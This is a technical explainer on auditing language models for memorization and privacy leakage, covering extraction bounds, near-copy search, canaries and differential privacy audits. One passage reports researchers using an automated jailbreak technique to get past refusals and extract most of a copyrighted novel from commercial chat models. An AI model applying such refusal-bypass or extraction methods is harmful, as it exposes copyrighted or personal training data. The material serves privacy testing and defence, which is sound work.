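A five-token continuation with ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3 has a probability limit of 1/6, so b is log2 6, or about 2.6 bits. An attacker who reaches this limit needs 4 calls for an even chance of extracting the continuation and 17 for a 95% chance.

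Reaching it is unrealistic, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker would have to know the rank of every correct token. The attacker would also have to change top-k for each token, while an API normally applies one setting to a whole call. With k = 3 throughout and a very high temperature, each token has a probability of about 1/3, so the five tokens appear together about once in 243 calls instead of once in six.

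The procedure for a set of protected texts is as follows:

1. Run the model once over each text and record the rank and probability of every token.
2. Give each token a value. If its rank r is at most m, the number of top tokens whose probabilities the API reveals, the value is 1/r. Otherwise it is the token's actual probability.
3. Slide a window of l tokens along each text and multiply the values inside it.
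4. Take the largest product found anywhere, p*, and report b = −log2 p*.

The second step matters for rare tokens. Suppose m is 20 and a correct token has rank 35 and probability 0.002. The procedure uses 0.002, although the limit would be 1/35, or 0.029, a difference of nearly four bits for this one token. Liu and colleagues consider 1/35 out of reach in practice, but a caller who can choose top-k freely could approach it. When m is small, b is therefore only an estimate, and m has to cover the whole vocabulary for b to be a limit on every setting.

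Even then, the ranks depend on the prompt, and nobody has proved that the original preceding text is the best prompt. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on 200 Enron texts, prompts found by automated search took hundreds of times more queries and were barely better than the original 50 preceding tokens. Using all the preceding text worked best.

The same run also gives the result of the standard test for every starting point, because greedy decoding reproduces a passage only if all its ranks are 1. Generating 50 tokens from each of the 951 starting points in a 1,000-token text would take 47,550 model steps. Testers usually reduce this by cutting the text into separate blocks, but that misses passages that cross a boundary.

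### Many protected texts

An attacker may need only one of the shop's tickets, no matter which. Suppose 1,000 protected sequences each have b = 20, so a call produces a given one with probability at most 2^-20, or about one in a million. By the union bound, the chance that a call produces any of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, which here is at most 1,000 × 2^-20, or about one in 1,050. The guarantee therefore falls by log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, from 20 bits to about 10.

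The union bound doesn't require the sequences to be independent, which is useful here because one customer's tickets resemble each other and neighbouring windows of a ticket share almost all their tokens. Such dependence can only make the bound overestimate the chance of a leak. The bound is usually too high anyway, since a prompt that starts like one ticket is unlikely to produce the other 999. A developer who wants to keep the chance of any leak below one in a million per call, without relying on this overestimate, needs a b of about 30 for each of the 1,000 sequences.

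### What the rank estimates show

Liu and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on Enron emails, and on Llama-3.1-8B with web pages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. On Llama, they examined 900,000 windows of 50 tokens. Sampling from the top 40 tokens extracted at most about 1.5% of the windows, even with 100,000 calls per window. The correct tokens that blocked the rest ranked as low as 126,122nd.

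The emails easiest to extract from GPT-2 were either repetitive, such as form letters and standard notices, or unusually worded but with beginnings that left few plausible continuations. Liu and colleagues warn that removing near-duplicates from the training data, a common precaution, may make the remaining texts more distinctive and so raise the worst-case risk, but they did not test this by retraining.

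A good membership test can't replace an extraction test, for the reason given in the section on definitions. Of the membership tests tried, the one that uses a reference model was the best at recognising training emails, but its scores had the weakest correlation with extraction cost. For all of the tests, the correlation was stronger for longer sequences.

One study of defences measured what share of BookSum, a collection of books, was extractable at b = 32. This threshold includes every sequence that an ideal attacker could extract in an average of about 4.3 billion calls or fewer, which would cost up to $4.3 million at a tenth of a cent per call.

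| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Extractable share at b = 32 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20% |
| Trained to follow instructions, then trained not to repeat its training text | 0.4% |
| The same, with limits on the API | 0.03% |

The last reduction was calculated, not measured by attacking a restricted API. When the API reveals fewer token probabilities, m is smaller, so fewer tokens receive the value 1/r. If the API hid the probabilities but still let callers set top-k and the temperature, the actual reduction could be smaller.

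Differentially private fine-tuning, tested only on GPT-2, also reduced extraction, but a stricter ε made little further difference, as described in the section on definitions. The experiments used different models and texts, so they don't show how much better the other defences are.

### Near copies and other gaps

The standard test requires an exact match, so it records a failure if a model reproduces a paragraph of a novel with one dash spaced differently. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count a continuation as a near copy if at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements turn it into the original. They define the risk as the total probability of all such continuations.

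There are too many near copies to add up their probabilities one by one. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a 50-token continuation has more than 10^12 variants with just two tokens replaced. Sampling takes about 300 calls to produce a single near copy if near copies have a total probability of 1%, and about 100,000 calls to measure a total probability of 0.1% reliably.

Their method uses beam search, which builds several continuations at once. At each step it keeps the 20 most probable partial texts and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. The last step produces up to 800 complete texts with known probabilities. The total probability of the near copies is a guaranteed lower limit on the risk. The search takes about as much computation as sampling 20 answers.

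The search finds most of the probability because tokens in memorized text rarely fall outside the top ranks. A token of rank r has probability at most 1/r, so if a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001, at most nine of its tokens can rank below first. Ten would bring the probability down to 1/1,024 or less. At most two can fall outside the top ten. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an older Llama model produced the exact text with probability 14.3%, while the near copies that the search found had a total probability of 71.6%.

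They also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data:

| Criterion | Exact copies | Near copies |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy answer matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Matches have a total probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Near copies matter more for larger models. Counting near copies raised the number of sequences from *The Great Gatsby* that passed the 0.001 threshold by 1,606 for Llama 2 70B and by 76 for Llama 2 7B. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact text could not appear because one of its tokens was outside the top 40.

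These figures aren't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' 20%, because a probability of 0.001 corresponds to a b of about 10, not 32, and the models and texts differ. The rank method also gives an upper limit on exact copies under ideal settings, whereas beam search gives a lower limit on near copies under one common setting. A provider with the weights can run both. If a text's b is high enough to seem safe but the search finds many near copies, the rank method has missed a real leak.

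Diffusion language models fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, so giving them the beginning of a text is not always the best way to test for memorization. In Wang and Asokan (2026), *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, revealing the first and last parts of a 100-token passage extracted up to three times as many exact texts as revealing the same number of tokens at the beginning. Asking the model to fill in only the blanks in a redacted copy of the training data, which an attacker might have, recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times the share of email addresses and phone numbers that the prefix test did.

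Sometimes a training text is valuable for its content rather than its exact wording, and tests that compare characters can miss leaks of that content. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open models only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models wrote questions and answers resembling those from their last stages of training. One generated arithmetic problem scored 0.70 for matching characters but 0.99 for similarity in meaning. A character-based test would have missed it, since the usual cut-off for approximate copying is 0.9. They estimate that such tests undercount this kind of leak at least tenfold. But they chose their cut-off for similarity in meaning by hand, and a model may write a typical arithmetic problem without having memorized it. The attack doesn't directly apply to closed models, because their users can't control these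 markers.

### Books from commercial models

On commercial APIs, testers usually can't see ranks, and chat models tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, therefore asked four models to continue the opening of a book. If the reply contained a long enough piece of the true text, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until the model refused, announced the end of the book or reached a limit on queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a published automated technique to get past the refusals, with up to 10,000 attempts per book.

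They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that came back in long, nearly exact passages:

1. Find the runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. Join runs that are separated by at most two words, and drop any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join what is left across gaps of up to ten words, and drop anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of matching words that remain by the length of the book.

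For example, two matching runs of 60 and 50 words with one changed word between them count as 110 words, but a single run of 60 words counts as zero. Repeated passages count once, and passages in the wrong order may not count. The score is designed to miss some copying so that it never counts a coincidental match.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
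|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

This book is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books, mostly ones that an open Llama model was already known to have memorized, and most runs had a recall of 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, with a recall of at least 94% on four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States. For one of the thirteen books, none of the models got past the opening. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 is about 3,700 words.

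Ahmed and colleagues do not claim that one model memorizes more than another. They chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible, and each figure describes a single run. The results are also loose lower bounds on what the models had memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and made more attempts. Much of the remaining output reused a book's plot and characters without copying its wording. The score does not count this kind of similarity, but it may matter under copyright law.

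The tests ran in August and September 2025, and all four companies have since released newer models. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the results that September and found in December that the method still worked on some of the systems. The percentages may not apply to current models, but testers can reuse the scoring method.

The control was a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training data for all four models ended. None of the models continued its opening correctly. One novel isn't enough to estimate how often the test gives false alarms, but a chance match of 100 words is very unlikely.

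### Text the model never saw

Shorter matches are weaker evidence of memorization, because models can also finish text they have never seen, such as the polite closing line in the section on definitions. Some researchers conclude that extraction in general is unreliable evidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that it is good evidence if the tester runs the same procedure on comparable texts the model can't have seen.

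They did this with OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the data ended. The model received 50 tokens and continued by greedy decoding:

| Length of the continuation | Reproduced exactly, training text | False positive rate, from later text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At ten tokens, the false positive rate is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. At 50 tokens, the later passages produced only one match, and the model had probably seen that text in training.

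The comparison also works with probabilities. The tester scores every text in the same way, for example by the probability of its exact continuation, and gives each suspected training text the value

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls. If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as a ticket, its value is 5/1,000. The tester claims memorization if the value is no higher than the false positive rate she chose in advance. With only 99 controls, the value can't fall below 1%, so she can't use a stricter rate.

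Comparison with controls can show that a high probability is weak evidence of memorization, or that a tiny one is strong evidence. In one comparison at a strict false positive rate, a ten-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token continuation needed only about 0.000009. After Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues subtracted a false positive rate of 0.1%, the memorized share was 1.06% for ten-token continuations and 2.64% for 50-token ones.

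The method also identifies prompts that can't show whether a text was in the training data. If a tester puts a text in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the model repeats training texts and new texts equally well, so the repetition is not evidence of memorization. A more realistic attack searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a target sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this attack to get a famous hockey quotation from Llama 2 13B, but it also produced a basketball player's remark from 2026, years after the model was trained.

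The false positive rate applies to each text separately, so a tester who checks 1,000 new texts at a rate of 1% should expect about ten false claims. The rate holds only if the controls are comparable to the texts being tested. Hayes and colleagues found that the model reproduced far less of the spam from another collection than of the Enron emails, but some of that difference may come from the type of email. A text that doesn't pass may still be memorized, since another prompt might bring it out.

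Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested single books by comparing each one with a later book by the same author. They first removed quotations from older works, because one recent novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was surely in the model's training data. With Llama 3.1 70B, the most probable remaining 50-token passage in each later book had a probability between 10^-27 and 10^-21. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

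The passages with the lowest probabilities pose almost no practical risk. A 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10^-21 would take about 3 × 10^21 calls, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand calls per second. Only 12.3% of the book was extractable within 100,000 calls, or 18.7% counting near copies. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call a text "extractably memorized" only if it beats the controls and can be produced within a realistic number of calls.

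### Controls through an API

A tester who sees only the model's output text has to estimate these probabilities by sampling. Ruling out a probability of 0.001 or higher with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 calls per text, none of which reproduce it. For 200 suspected texts and 200 controls, that is 1.2 million calls, or $1,200 at $0.001 per call.

The shop is in a better position, because it can create its controls before it fine-tunes the model. It should set aside a random group of customers and keep all their tickets out of the training data. If it set aside individual tickets, a customer's phone number could appear in both the training data and a control. The model might then complete the control from memory, which would raise the threshold and hide a real leak. The shop should also resample customers, not tickets, when it calculates an interval for the leak rate.

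The controls also help test for short secrets. A ten-token match in ordinary prose is weak evidence, but a model is very unlikely to guess a stranger's phone number. If the model gives the right number for many training tickets and for none of the controls, the numbers come from the training data. If it gives the same phone number for both groups, it has probably learned the shop's own number, which appears in every reply.

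## Testing whether a training record or a personal attribute can be inferred

Even if the shop's fine-tuned model never writes out a customer's phone number, it can still reveal whose tickets were in its training data. In membership inference, an adversary who has a copy of a complaint checks whether the model assigns its wording a higher probability than expected for text it was not trained on. If so, the complaint was probably in the data, which would mean its author has had a dispute with the shop. In attribute inference, an adversary who already knows that a customer is in the data tries to learn something else about him, such as whether he returned a product for medical reasons.

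### Planting canaries in the training data

The shop gets the most reliable membership test if it starts before training:

1. Write 2,000 canary tickets by one recipe, with invented customers and random details.
2. Flip a coin for each ticket. Heads puts it in the training data, and tails keeps it out as a control.
3. Train the model as usual.
4. Score every canary, for example by how much more probable it is under the fine-tuned model than under the original one.
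5. Flag the canaries with the highest scores as "in", and compare these guesses with the coin flips.

Coin flips decided which canaries went into the training data, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the effect of training. Suppose 1,000 canaries were included and 1,000 were left out, and the test flags 100 of the included canaries and 10 of the others. The true positive rate (TPR) is then 10% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 1%.

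Differential privacy says that any result is at most e^ε times as likely with a record as without it, apart from the small allowance δ. "The test flags this canary" is one such result, so

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

With a negligible δ, this gives ln(0.10/0.01), or about 2.3. The same argument applied to canaries the test does not flag gives ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.1, and the auditor reports the larger value.

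Both rates are estimates, so the auditor should use the unfavourable end of each confidence interval, as in the formula in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The true positive rate could be as low as 8.2% and the false positive rate as high as 1.83%. With 95% confidence, ε is then at least ln(0.082/0.0183), or about 1.5. If the shop's supplier promised ε = 1, the promise is false, perhaps because of a programming error. If the supplier promised ε = 8, the audit has found no fault, but a better attack might find one.

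This conversion depends heavily on the false positive rate. A test that flags 550 of the planted canaries and 450 of the others has an advantage of 0.10, slightly more than the 0.09 in the example, but gives an ε of only ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Auditors therefore usually report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

### Two thousand guesses about one model

The confidence limits above assume independent trials, but guesses about 2,000 canaries in one model are not independent because they all depend on the same training run. Xiang and colleagues point out that the usual Clopper–Pearson interval does not apply in that case. Auditors used to get independent trials by training the model thousands of times, which is impractical for a large language model.

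Steinke and colleagues found a way around the problem in 2023. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it step by step. The auditor makes at most r guesses and abstains on the other canaries. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach a given total than the number of heads in r flips of a biased coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This holds even if the guesses depend strongly on one another, because independent coin flips chose the canaries. If δ is above zero, the bound needs a small extra term.

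In the example, the auditor decides beforehand to guess "in" for the 110 highest scores, and 100 guesses are correct. For a coin to have at least a 5% chance of landing heads 100 or more times in 110 flips, its probability of heads must be at least about 0.85. Setting e^ε/(1 + e^ε) to 0.85 gives an ε of about 1.7. This is slightly higher than 1.5 because only one rate needs a confidence limit instead of two.

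The number of guesses also limits the ε an audit can show. With 100 guesses, a δ of 10^-5 and 99% confidence, the highest possible ε is 2.99, even if every guess is right and the model was trained without any protection. A low ε may therefore come from too few guesses or a weak attack. Shi and Ma (2025) prove in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* a more general limit for auditors who see only outputs. Without assumptions about how the outputs are distributed, any auditor who rarely fails a system that meets its privacy guarantee will almost always pass some system that doesn't.

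### Canaries that are easier to spot

An audit's result also depends on the choice of canaries. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who plant strings of random tokens underestimate leakage, because some unusual texts are much easier to memorize than others. Their canaries consist of an ordinary text followed by a secret, usually a single token. The most effective secret was a new token that they added to the model's vocabulary and used nowhere else.

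On a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a simple test of how well the model predicted each canary detected 49.6% of the planted canaries at a 1% false positive rate. With the older random canaries, it detected 4.2%. These rates correspond to ε values of 3.9 and 1.4, without accounting for confidence limits.

They then audited GPT-2 models that they had fine-tuned with a privacy guarantee of ε = 4, after planting about half of 1,000 canaries in the training data. The table shows the average ε they measured over four runs, with 95% confidence.

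| Secret at the end of the canary | Measured ε |
|---|---|
| A new token | 0.97 |
| A pair of tokens that rarely occur together | 0.54 |
| One of the rarest tokens in the data | 0.49 |
| The token the original model finds least likely | 0.23 |
| A random token | 0.09 |

Even the best canaries recovered only a quarter of the promised ε, and only when the model was trained on each canary about 100 times, with training covering only the secret. The measured ε was 0 when the model was trained on each canary about once, or when training covered the canary's whole text. No real support ticket contains a token that exists nowhere else, so the top row describes a worst case rather than a typical customer.

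Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, try to make canaries that resemble real records more closely. They ask the original model to write texts in the format of the private data and sample them at temperatures between 0.8 and 3, which makes them odd but mostly readable. With Gemma 3 12B and the Enron emails, these canaries gave stronger signals than earlier types under LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Because the texts contain no private data, a developer can read them and plant several copies of one without exposing anyone's data.

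Boglioni and colleagues instead optimized the canaries, which more than doubled the measured ε in some settings. They worked with image classifiers, where a program can change pixels gradually, which it cannot do with words.

### When the model already exists

Most testers start after the model has been trained, so they can't add their own test records to the training data. They can collect texts that were in the training data and texts that were not, but the two groups weren't assigned at random. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem this causes. Suppose the known members are books from before 2020, the known non-members are books from after 2023, and the system under test ignores its training data completely. A classifier can still separate the groups by vocabulary and topic, and an audit that attributes this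 success to the system will wrongly report a leak.

**Identifiers that occur naturally.** Some training texts contain random strings that a tester can imitate perfectly, such as file hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency addresses. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses them as ready-made canaries, so the tester doesn't have to choose at random which canaries to plant in the training data. For each real identifier in a suspect document, the tester generates 127 new ones of the same type and ranks all 128 by how strongly the model seems to recognize them. If the model never saw the real one, it is equally likely to land at any rank, because only chance distinguishes it from the others.

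With Pythia 12B and code from GitHub, a real identifier from the training data scored better than a generated one 71.8% of the time. For identifiers from held-out code, the figure was 51.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Rossi and colleagues then used a classifier to combine several scores and tested whether the ranks of 100 identifiers were evenly spread. They kept each real identifier and its generated imitations together, so that related strings could not appear in both the classifier's training data and the data used to check it.

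The test detected training data in all 31 combinations of model and training collection, with p-values below 0.01. It raised no false alarms in seven tests on data not used to train the models, where the lowest p-value was 0.066. Those seven tests alone are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 30%, and six of them reuse the same two held-out collections.

The generator has to copy the format of real hashes exactly. If real hashes use lowercase letters and the imitations use capitals, the ranks will be uneven even if the model never saw the originals. Rossi and colleagues confirmed that such mismatches cause false alarms. A hash may also appear on many web pages, so a positive result shows that the string was in the training data, but not that the tester's copy of the document was.

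A tester can use the same ranking to audit a promised ε. If the promise holds, the tester picks the real one from c candidates with probability at most e^ε/(c − 1 + e^ε). Using more candidates raises the highest ε that an audit can show. If the tester picks correctly for all 197 identifiers, the audit shows an ε of about 4.2 with two candidates per identifier and about 7.6 with 32.

Cebere and colleagues' "zero-run" audit allows members and non-members to differ and estimates by how much. A classifier without access to the audited model is trained to tell members from non-members by their text alone. Its estimate of the probability that a text is a member is the propensity score. If the score is 0.8, the odds of membership are already 4 to 1 before anyone queries the model, and differential privacy limits only how much the model can raise them.

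The audit therefore discards some of the guesses at random, and it discards more of them when membership is easier to guess from the text alone. When testing whether ε could be 0, it keeps each guess about a text that scores 0.8 with probability 0.625. The chance that a guess is both correct and kept is then at most 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the same as for a text that gives no clue to its membership. The theorem for planted canaries applies to the remaining guesses.

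In one experiment, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and text from a separate GPT-2 model served as non-members. Leakage was measured by μ, the distance between two bell curves with standard deviation 1 that are as hard to tell apart as the model's results when trained with and without a given record.

| Training passes | μ without correction | μ with correction, across six classifiers |
|---|---|---|
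| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172 to 0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498 to 0.577 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670 to 0.758 |

At μ = 1.856, an adversary with a 1% false positive rate would identify about 32% of members, compared with about 5% at μ = 0.670. The uncorrected figures are not valid limits because they also count differences between real and generated text. The corrected figures are cautious lower limits, so the gap between the two columns doesn't show how much of the apparent leakage was false. The corrected figures still rise with longer training.

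The correction needs texts that could plausibly belong to either group. The Enron emails and the spam collection that Hayes and colleagues compared in the extraction experiments described earlier do not meet this requirement. Classifiers separated the two almost perfectly, and the corrected limit was 0. The correction also depends on accurate propensity scores. If the classifier misses a difference between the groups, the audit will attribute that difference to the model, so Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier for others to try to beat.

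### When the API returns only text

All these scores use the probability the model gives to a text, which several leading APIs no longer return. Panda and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which attackers obtained probabilities from APIs that did not return them directly, but providers have since closed several of the options callers had.

A tester who can see only the model's output text can send the beginning of a canary and count how often the secret follows. This takes thousands of calls for each canary (see the section on extraction). It also misses canaries that are still very unlikely to appear, even though training made them much more probable.

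Mitchell and colleagues used text more efficiently by training a second model on text that the fine-tuned model had written, then scoring the original canaries with the second model. A canary may shift word choices slightly throughout the text without ever appearing in it, and the second model accumulates these shifts. They report strong membership inference from the text alone, and some reconstruction. An outsider could try this with saved API answers, but their text was meant to imitate the private data. A shop assistant's replies about delivery times would probably carry less of the signal.

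### Audits of noisy answers

The shop's ticket sorter from the section on contexts, in which groups of old tickets vote and the system adds noise to the count, leaks a little with every answer. *Auditing Private Prediction* measures each answer separately using Rényi differential privacy, a definition of privacy that lets the leakage from each answer be added together. An auditor can't simply treat the whole sequence of answers as one result, since even 100 answers with two possible labels have 2^100 possible sequences. The definition's order, α, determines how heavily rare results count.

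Suppose the sorter answers "refund" 60% of the time with a canary ticket among the examples and 50% of the time without it. At order 2, the leak per answer is

ln(0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5) = ln 1.04 = 0.039

If the system draws fresh noise for every answer, 100 repetitions of the query leak 100 times as much, or 3.9. The auditor recalculates this total using confidence limits for the two rates, then compares it with the system's stated limit at the same order. Adding up ε instead would give 100 × ln(0.5/0.4), or 22. The privacy loss reaches 22 only if all 100 answers are the other label. The probability of that is about 10^-30 without the canary and less with it, which is far below any practical δ.

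The study tested several adversaries against four such systems. Adversaries who could choose their queries, and in practice repeated one query, learned much more than those limited to natural queries. The systems also leaked more when an adversary could easily influence how the voting models answered.

### Records that depend on one another

The shop should flip one coin per customer to decide whether all of that customer's tickets go in or stay out. If it writes 1,000 canary tickets about 20 invented customers, it then makes only 20 independent choices. Even an auditor who guesses all 20 correctly can show only that ε is at least 1.8, with 95% confidence.

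Dependence can also hide leakage, as in the extraction test when one customer's tickets are in both the training data and the controls. Cebere and colleagues describe the same problem in wildlife photographs, where consecutive frames show the same animal. Two emails from one thread would cause it too, since the second usually quotes the first.

**Repeated records.** When one person has k records, the limit on the factor by which their data can change the probability of a result grows from e^ε to e^(kε) (see the section on definitions). δ also grows, and *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, which multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). For a customer with 50 tickets and ε = 0.1, a δ of 10^-5 becomes about 0.014.

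Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repeating a value in fine-tuning data affects whether an attacker can recover it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained for three passes. Their attacker saw only the model's text output and knew the words before each value. The table shows how many copies it took for the attacker to recover at least half of the values.

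| Model | Ordinary training | Limit on each record's influence, no noise | Differential privacy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 copies | 50 copies | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 copies | 20 copies | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 copies | 50 copies | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

With differential privacy, the attacker recovered none of the values, even at 50 copies. The privacy guarantee does not explain this, because Noor and colleagues limited the influence of each copy separately, and for 50 copies the formal limit is a factor of e^250, which is too large to rule out recovery. The result is therefore evidence only about the attacks they tried. The 50-copy group had 80 values, so a true success rate of up to about 4% could still have produced no recoveries. Each group used different values, so the table compares similar secrets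 rather than the same secret at different numbers of copies.

VaultGemma is the only model whose makers used differential privacy in its original training. It may resist later memorization for that reason, but one model is not enough to tell.

Other people's records can reveal whether someone is ill. Suppose Anna lives with nine relatives, and an infection always spreads to all ten of them. A clinic publishes how many of them are ill, with noise that gives ε = 0.5 for each record. The true count is 0 if Anna is well and 10 if she is ill. Removing her record changes the count by at most one, but the published number can be up to e^5 (about 148) times as likely under one of these counts as under the other.

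Kifer and Machanavajjhala used this kind of dependence in "No free lunch in data privacy" (2011) to argue that no method can offer both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose. Defenders of differential privacy reply that Anna's record added almost nothing, since the clinic would have revealed the same fact without it. Both points are right, because differential privacy limits the effect of a record but not everything an observer can learn about a person.

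Membership tests have the same problem. Humphries and colleagues showed in 2023 that dependence among training records can greatly increase the success of standard attacks, so tests on independent records can understate the risk. If the data included all the tickets from one branch of the shop and none from another, an adversary could combine weak signals from a hundred tickets to infer which branch took part. At ε = 0.1 per ticket, the limit for a hundred tickets is a factor of about 22,000.

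### Guessing an attribute

An adversary may correctly guess the missing part of a record even if the model leaks nothing. If most people who return a certain knee brace do so for medical reasons, a model with no data on a particular customer will also predict "medical". *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls failing to account for this baseline a common pitfall and cites a 2022 study by Jayaraman and Evans. A test must compare the adversary's accuracy with that of a predictor that has the same information but was not trained on the record.

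Suppose the model correctly names the reason for a return for 70% of 500 customers in its training data, and the most common reason accounts for 60% of returns. Compared with always guessing the most common reason, the adversary's advantage is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.25. But if the model is also right for 68% of 500 customers whom the shop kept out of training, the advantage from training on the record is only (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.06. The 95% interval for the two-point difference runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the test has not shown that the model leaks this attribute.

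The simplest way to set a known baseline is to plant invented customers and choose each one's attribute by a coin flip. General knowledge then doesn't help an adversary guess the attribute, so without a leak the adversary is right about half the time.

Kalemaj and colleagues get the same baseline without changing the training data. For each record, a coin flip decides whether the attacker sees the true attribute or a substitute that another model predicts from the rest of the record. The attacker then guesses whether the attribute is real. A company that updates its model regularly can generate the substitutes with an earlier version, trained before the record arrived. If the substitutes are unrealistic, the attacker can spot them without using the audited model, and the audit will overstate the leak unless it corrects for this. The method detected about as much memorization as audits that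 do change the data, but the experiments covered advertising data and images, not language models.

### A guarantee for membership is weaker for attributes

The ε in a privacy guarantee also depends on which two datasets the guarantee compares. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset has a record that the other lacks, which matches membership inference. Substitute adjacency matches attribute inference, where the attacker usually knows that the record is present and compares two versions of it, one with "medical" and one with "wrong size". According to Pradhan and colleagues, most software for differentially private training calculates ε under add/remove adjacency.

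Private training limits how far any record can push the model in one step, and adds noise in proportion to that limit. Replacing a record with one that pushes the opposite way changes the total twice as much as removing it, while the noise stays the same. By the general rule, a guarantee of (ε, δ) for adding or removing a record becomes (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for replacing one. An ε of 4 becomes 8, which raises the limit on the change in odds from a factor of 55 to nearly 3,000, and a δ of 10^-5 becomes about 0.0006. An exact calculation for the training method gives a smaller increase.

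Pradhan and colleagues tested whether attackers can use the difference between the add/remove ε and the substitute ε. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image model thousands of times, half the time with a target record and half with a substitute designed to push the model's weights in the opposite direction. The measured leakage exceeded the add/remove ε but stayed within the substitute ε, and a text classifier gave the same result. In a small network trained from scratch, leakage exceeded the add/remove ε when attackers could set a record's gradient directly, but not when they could change only the record itself. The excess was smaller when each training step used a smaller share of the data.

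The add/remove guarantee doesn't cover substitution, so these results don't break it. A shop that promises customers that nobody can learn why they returned a product should ask its supplier for the ε for substitution.

An auditor has to measure ε under the same definition the provider used. Planted canaries test the add/remove ε, because a coin flip decides whether each record is present. Natural identifiers compare one string with another in its place, so they test the substitute ε, which is the definition Rossi and colleagues use. If a provider promises an add/remove ε of 3 and an audit with natural identifiers measures 4, the provider may have kept its promise, because the same training can have a substitute ε of up to 6.
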